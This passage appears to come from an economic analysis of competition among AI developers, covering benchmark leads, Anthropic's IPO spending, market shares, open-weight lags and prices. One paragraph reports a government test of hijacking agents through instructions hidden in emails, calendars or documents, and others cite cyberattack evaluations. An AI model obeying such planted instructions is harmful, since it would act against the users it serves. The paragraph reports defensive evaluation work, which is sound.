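Some changes of lead may be noise. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, released two weeks later, scores 157.7. The uncertainty range for each score spans about ten points, though errors that shift every score equally wouldn't affect the ranking. Some changes of lead also occur within one company, as when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro outscored its GPT-5.4 Pro.

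The same table weakly suggests that work on one sector can raise the general score. GPT-4.1, which Epoch AI describes as optimised for coding, scores 8 points higher than a version of GPT-4o from five months earlier. But some of that gain may reflect general progress over those months, and the index includes coding tests.

### What a general developer spends money on

Anthropic disclosed its accounts when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Its revenue was $16.3 billion. The net loss of $80.7 billion is a poor guide to investment, because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

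The spending figure covers both training models and running them for customers, so it doesn't separate investment in base models from investment in agent systems, let alone spending on coding from spending on medicine. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites a New York Times tally of agreements, some of them conditional, worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade for chips, data centres and computing power. These future commitments are no easier to divide, because most of the capacity could serve a bank as easily as a software company.

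Revenue is a better guide to which customers matter. Hindustan Times attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. InterCapital, an investment firm, puts annualised revenue from the coding agent Claude Code at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was about $4.7 billion, or $19 billion annualised, so at February's rate Claude Code would have brought in roughly 13% of it. Coding's full share must be larger, since programmers also use Claude through other companies' products.

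A developer with these customers has good reason to invest in length capability, as the two-dimensional account predicts, but it might do so even if no programmer paid for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI improve AI, and says Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If coding agents speed up a developer's own research, they help it build products for every sector. The boundary value of length capability in the coding market leaves out that benefit, so heavy investment in coding agents may be weak evidence of what software companies want.

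Specialised firms face a simpler choice because they sell to one sector. Alphabet funds both Waymo's driving systems and Google's general Gemini models, so it doesn't rely on a general model alone to deliver driverless taxis. However, much of the cost of a driverless service goes on cars, sensors and depots. The Waymo and Gemini budgets therefore buy different kinds of things and can't satisfy the equal-cost condition in the race reversal.

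Medical organizations buy AI from both general developers and specialist companies. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) lists the Mayo Clinic as a customer of Microsoft, Google Cloud and the medical AI company Abridge, with different tools for different clinical work. The drug company Sanofi works with OpenAI to speed up drug development. Some of what general developers spend on training therefore also supports drug discovery, but their accounts don't show how much.

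### Do the same developers lead everywhere?

Costa gathers market shares from several sources, including two venture capital firms with a financial interest in the results. Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in OpenAI. Costa also cites an independent panel of about 1,000 companies.

| Source | What it measures | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, 2025 | Share of businesses' spending on language models | 27% | 40% |
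| Andreessen Horowitz, January 2026 | Share of large firms that run its models in production | 78% | 44% |
| Independent panel | Share of companies that use it | About 85% | About 55% |

Each investor's figures favour the company it backs, but all the figures could be right. If fewer firms use Anthropic but it still receives more money, its average customer must spend about 2.6 times as much as OpenAI's. Coding could explain this difference, since Costa reports that agents use roughly seven times as much text as single prompts. Uber gave coding agents to about 5,000 engineers and used up its 2026 AI budget by April.

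Menlo Ventures estimates Anthropic's share of spending on AI for coding at 54%, higher than its 40% share overall. If both figures measure the same kind of spending, Anthropic's share outside coding is below 40%. No independent source in Costa's paper confirms the 54%, but a higher share in coding is consistent with Anthropic's known focus on it.

Different companies lead in other fields, such as Waymo in driverless taxis and OpenAI in mathematical proofs, but they do so with very different systems.

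Comparisons between general models are more informative. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% at turning software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles, 71% to 66%, but that five-point gap is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

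The best model also differs between tasks within the legal profession. Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, started with only OpenAI's models. Costa recounts that in 2025 Harvey's own tests found "no longer a single best model". Google's Gemini was strongest at drafting, and OpenAI's o3 at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now sends different tasks to different developers' models. This is evidence against a single index for legal work, but Harvey didn't test whether task length or error tolerance explains the difference.

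Most large firms buy from several developers. In the Andreessen Horowitz survey, 81% used at least three families of models in January 2026, up from 68% in mid-2025. Costa argues that firms use several because developers have become good at different things. But firms also want protection against outages and price rises, and JPMorgan has said that it doesn't want to be "beholden" to one provider. A firm might also use a cheap model for easy tasks and an expensive one for hard tasks, which makes sense even if a single scale captures how capable each model is. To rule out this last explanation, researchers would have to check whether firms choose between equally priced models according to the task.

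Customers don't simply follow the leader on the index either. When each lead lasts seven weeks, the leader changes about seven times a year, yet Menlo Ventures found that only 11% of business teams had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Switching costs could explain much of this. Because few customers switch, market share responds slowly to small gains in general capability, so developers have less reason to use such gains to win a rival's customers.

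### How quickly cheap followers catch up

*The Task Frontier Race* predicts that cheaper systems will catch up fastest on long tasks that tolerate error. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer a partial test. Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed models by finding the earliest closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several such estimates. Others come from CAISI, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), which uses an index by Artificial Analysis.

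| What the tests cover | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| General capability | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability | CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months |
| Short cyber tasks | AISI, July 2026 | 4 months |
| Long simulated cyberattacks | AISI, July 2026 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber tasks | CAISI, July 2026 | About 4 months |
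| Cyber tasks | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |

Estimates for general capability differ from one another as much as estimates for different subjects do, so most of the contrasts in the table mean little. Lags also change over time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include the leading open-weight ones, have trailed American models by 4 to 14 months since 2023.

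AISI's two figures are easier to compare because the same team tested the same model, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The best-documented long test is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on that test as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2.

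The simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a mistake usually only wastes time. GLM-5.2 was further behind on this long, error-tolerant task than on short ones, although the theory predicts that followers should catch up fastest on tasks of this kind. Likewise, DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks but performed worse than a seven-month-old one in the simulated attack.

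These results count against the prediction about followers but give some support to the idea of a separate capability for long tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 roughly tied on short tasks, but Opus 4.6 got further in the simulated attack, which a single index wouldn't predict. The evidence is weak because AISI ran each model only about ten times and used far fewer long tests than short ones. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI can't tell whether it lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

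CAISI's software tests also cast doubt on the prediction. In PortBench, a model translates a command-line program into another language with a working version to copy, much as Claude did in the Bun rewrite. GLM-5.2's translations passed 42% of the hidden checks, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5 and 80% for Mythos Preview. All the models scored at least 95% on three sets of competition mathematics problems. These problems are too easy to measure GLM-5.2's gap in mathematics, so the results can't establish that it trails by more on long tasks.

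The PortBench gap may be wide mainly because CAISI keeps that test private, rather than because of task length. The problems in SWE-bench Verified are public, and GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by only 6 points on that test. GLM-5.2's developers may have trained it on material close to those problems. If so, a follower that looks close on public coding tests could be much further behind in real programming.

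There is even less evidence from work where a single failure is unacceptable. CAISI tested whether attackers could hijack an agent by hiding instructions in its emails, calendar or documents. None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but when software kept searching for new ones, GLM-5.2 resisted for fewer rounds than the American closed models. This fits the prediction that the best models keep an advantage in such work, but the test covered only one kind of attack.

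A lag measured in months can also understate the gap in ability, because a model that matches one from four months earlier can still be much less useful than the current leader. AISI says Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the biggest jumps in cyber capability it has seen. In CAISI's test of turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about two months earlier, scored 57%.

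### What prices reveal

Open-weight models are often far cheaper. AISI compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together receive 88% to 89% of businesses' spending on language models, according to Costa. This seems to contradict the prediction that cheap systems do well in error-tolerant work such as coding. If only reliability and price mattered, nobody would pay 45 times as much for such work.

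But shares of spending understate the use of cheap models. If customers gave the same number of these tasks to Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro, V4-Pro would receive only about 2% of the spending. Testing the prediction requires counting the tasks completed in each sector. Even then, customers might avoid a cheap model because of poor support or concern about its origin.

List prices can't show whether the best models earn a larger premium in work where few errors are acceptable, because developers generally charge by the amount of text. A hospital and a game studio see the same list price for the same model. Any larger premium would instead appear in how often hospitals choose the expensive model, or in private contracts.

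An invented example from Costa shows how much that choice could depend on the cost of failure. A model that costs 24 cents per attempt resolves 75% of customer-support tickets, and another that costs 13.2 cents resolves 45%. The expensive model costs 32 cents per resolved ticket and the cheap one about 29 cents, so the cheap one is the better buy if a failure only means trying again. But the cheap model also fails about 0.9 more times per resolved ticket. If each failure costs more than 3 cents in annoyed customers or staff time, the expensive model is the better buy, and mistakes in medicine cost far more than that.

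### Pauses and a shift towards reliability

The Indian Express reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. In 2026, Anthropic also moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. These decisions could mean that reliability has become the scarcer capability, a change the theory allows for once systems can handle the length of most tasks.

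The decisions also have more ordinary explanations. Security work may protect a model from theft or prevent it from attacking other computers, but neither makes the model better at setting a medical dose. Reliability can mean keeping a service online. The Indian Express reports Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning existing customers spent about nine times as much as a year earlier. Growth that fast could make a service harder to keep online in any sector.

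The staff transfer is also small next to Anthropic's other spending. Even if each engineer cost $1 million a year, 150 of them would cost $75 million over six months, less than 1% of what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Skilled engineers may be harder to replace than money, but the transfer alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed direction.

A one-dimensional race can explain a delay too. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. The median lead is seven weeks, so a developer that delayed by two months could lose first place. We would therefore expect developers to delay only briefly or when their rivals do the same. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry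 does. He also concludes that Anthropic plays down in the filing its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

If he is right, Anthropic is racing in the strict sense, because it would invest less if its rivals held back. However, a company has reason to play down expensive caution in a filing meant to attract investors, so the filing may understate how cautious Anthropic would be in practice. Under either reading, we can't tell whether Anthropic would spend its next dollar on models that can do longer tasks or on models that make fewer errors.

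### How a reversal could stay hidden

Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on AI. Of this, $9 billion goes on a model and data centres that serve everyone, $500 million on tools that let programmers' agents work for longer, and $500 million on checks that make hospital software more reliable. The two sectors have received opposite investments, as the race reversal predicts. But the accounts might show only the $10 billion total, which is also what an outsider would expect to see in a one-dimensional race.

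Finding the reversal would require a developer to disclose what each project cost, how much it expected the project to improve each capability, and which equally costly alternative it rejected. Splitting total spending into training and customer use wouldn't be enough, because either kind of spending can improve both capabilities.

Spending records from specialised firms could reveal more with less detail, provided that the firms start from the same base model. If a coding company and a medical company both licensed the same version of Claude, their additional spending would show what each added for its own customers. The records would still need to separate engineering from sales, permits and liability insurance, because the latter three may cost a medical company far more than a coding company even if both want the same improvement in the AI.
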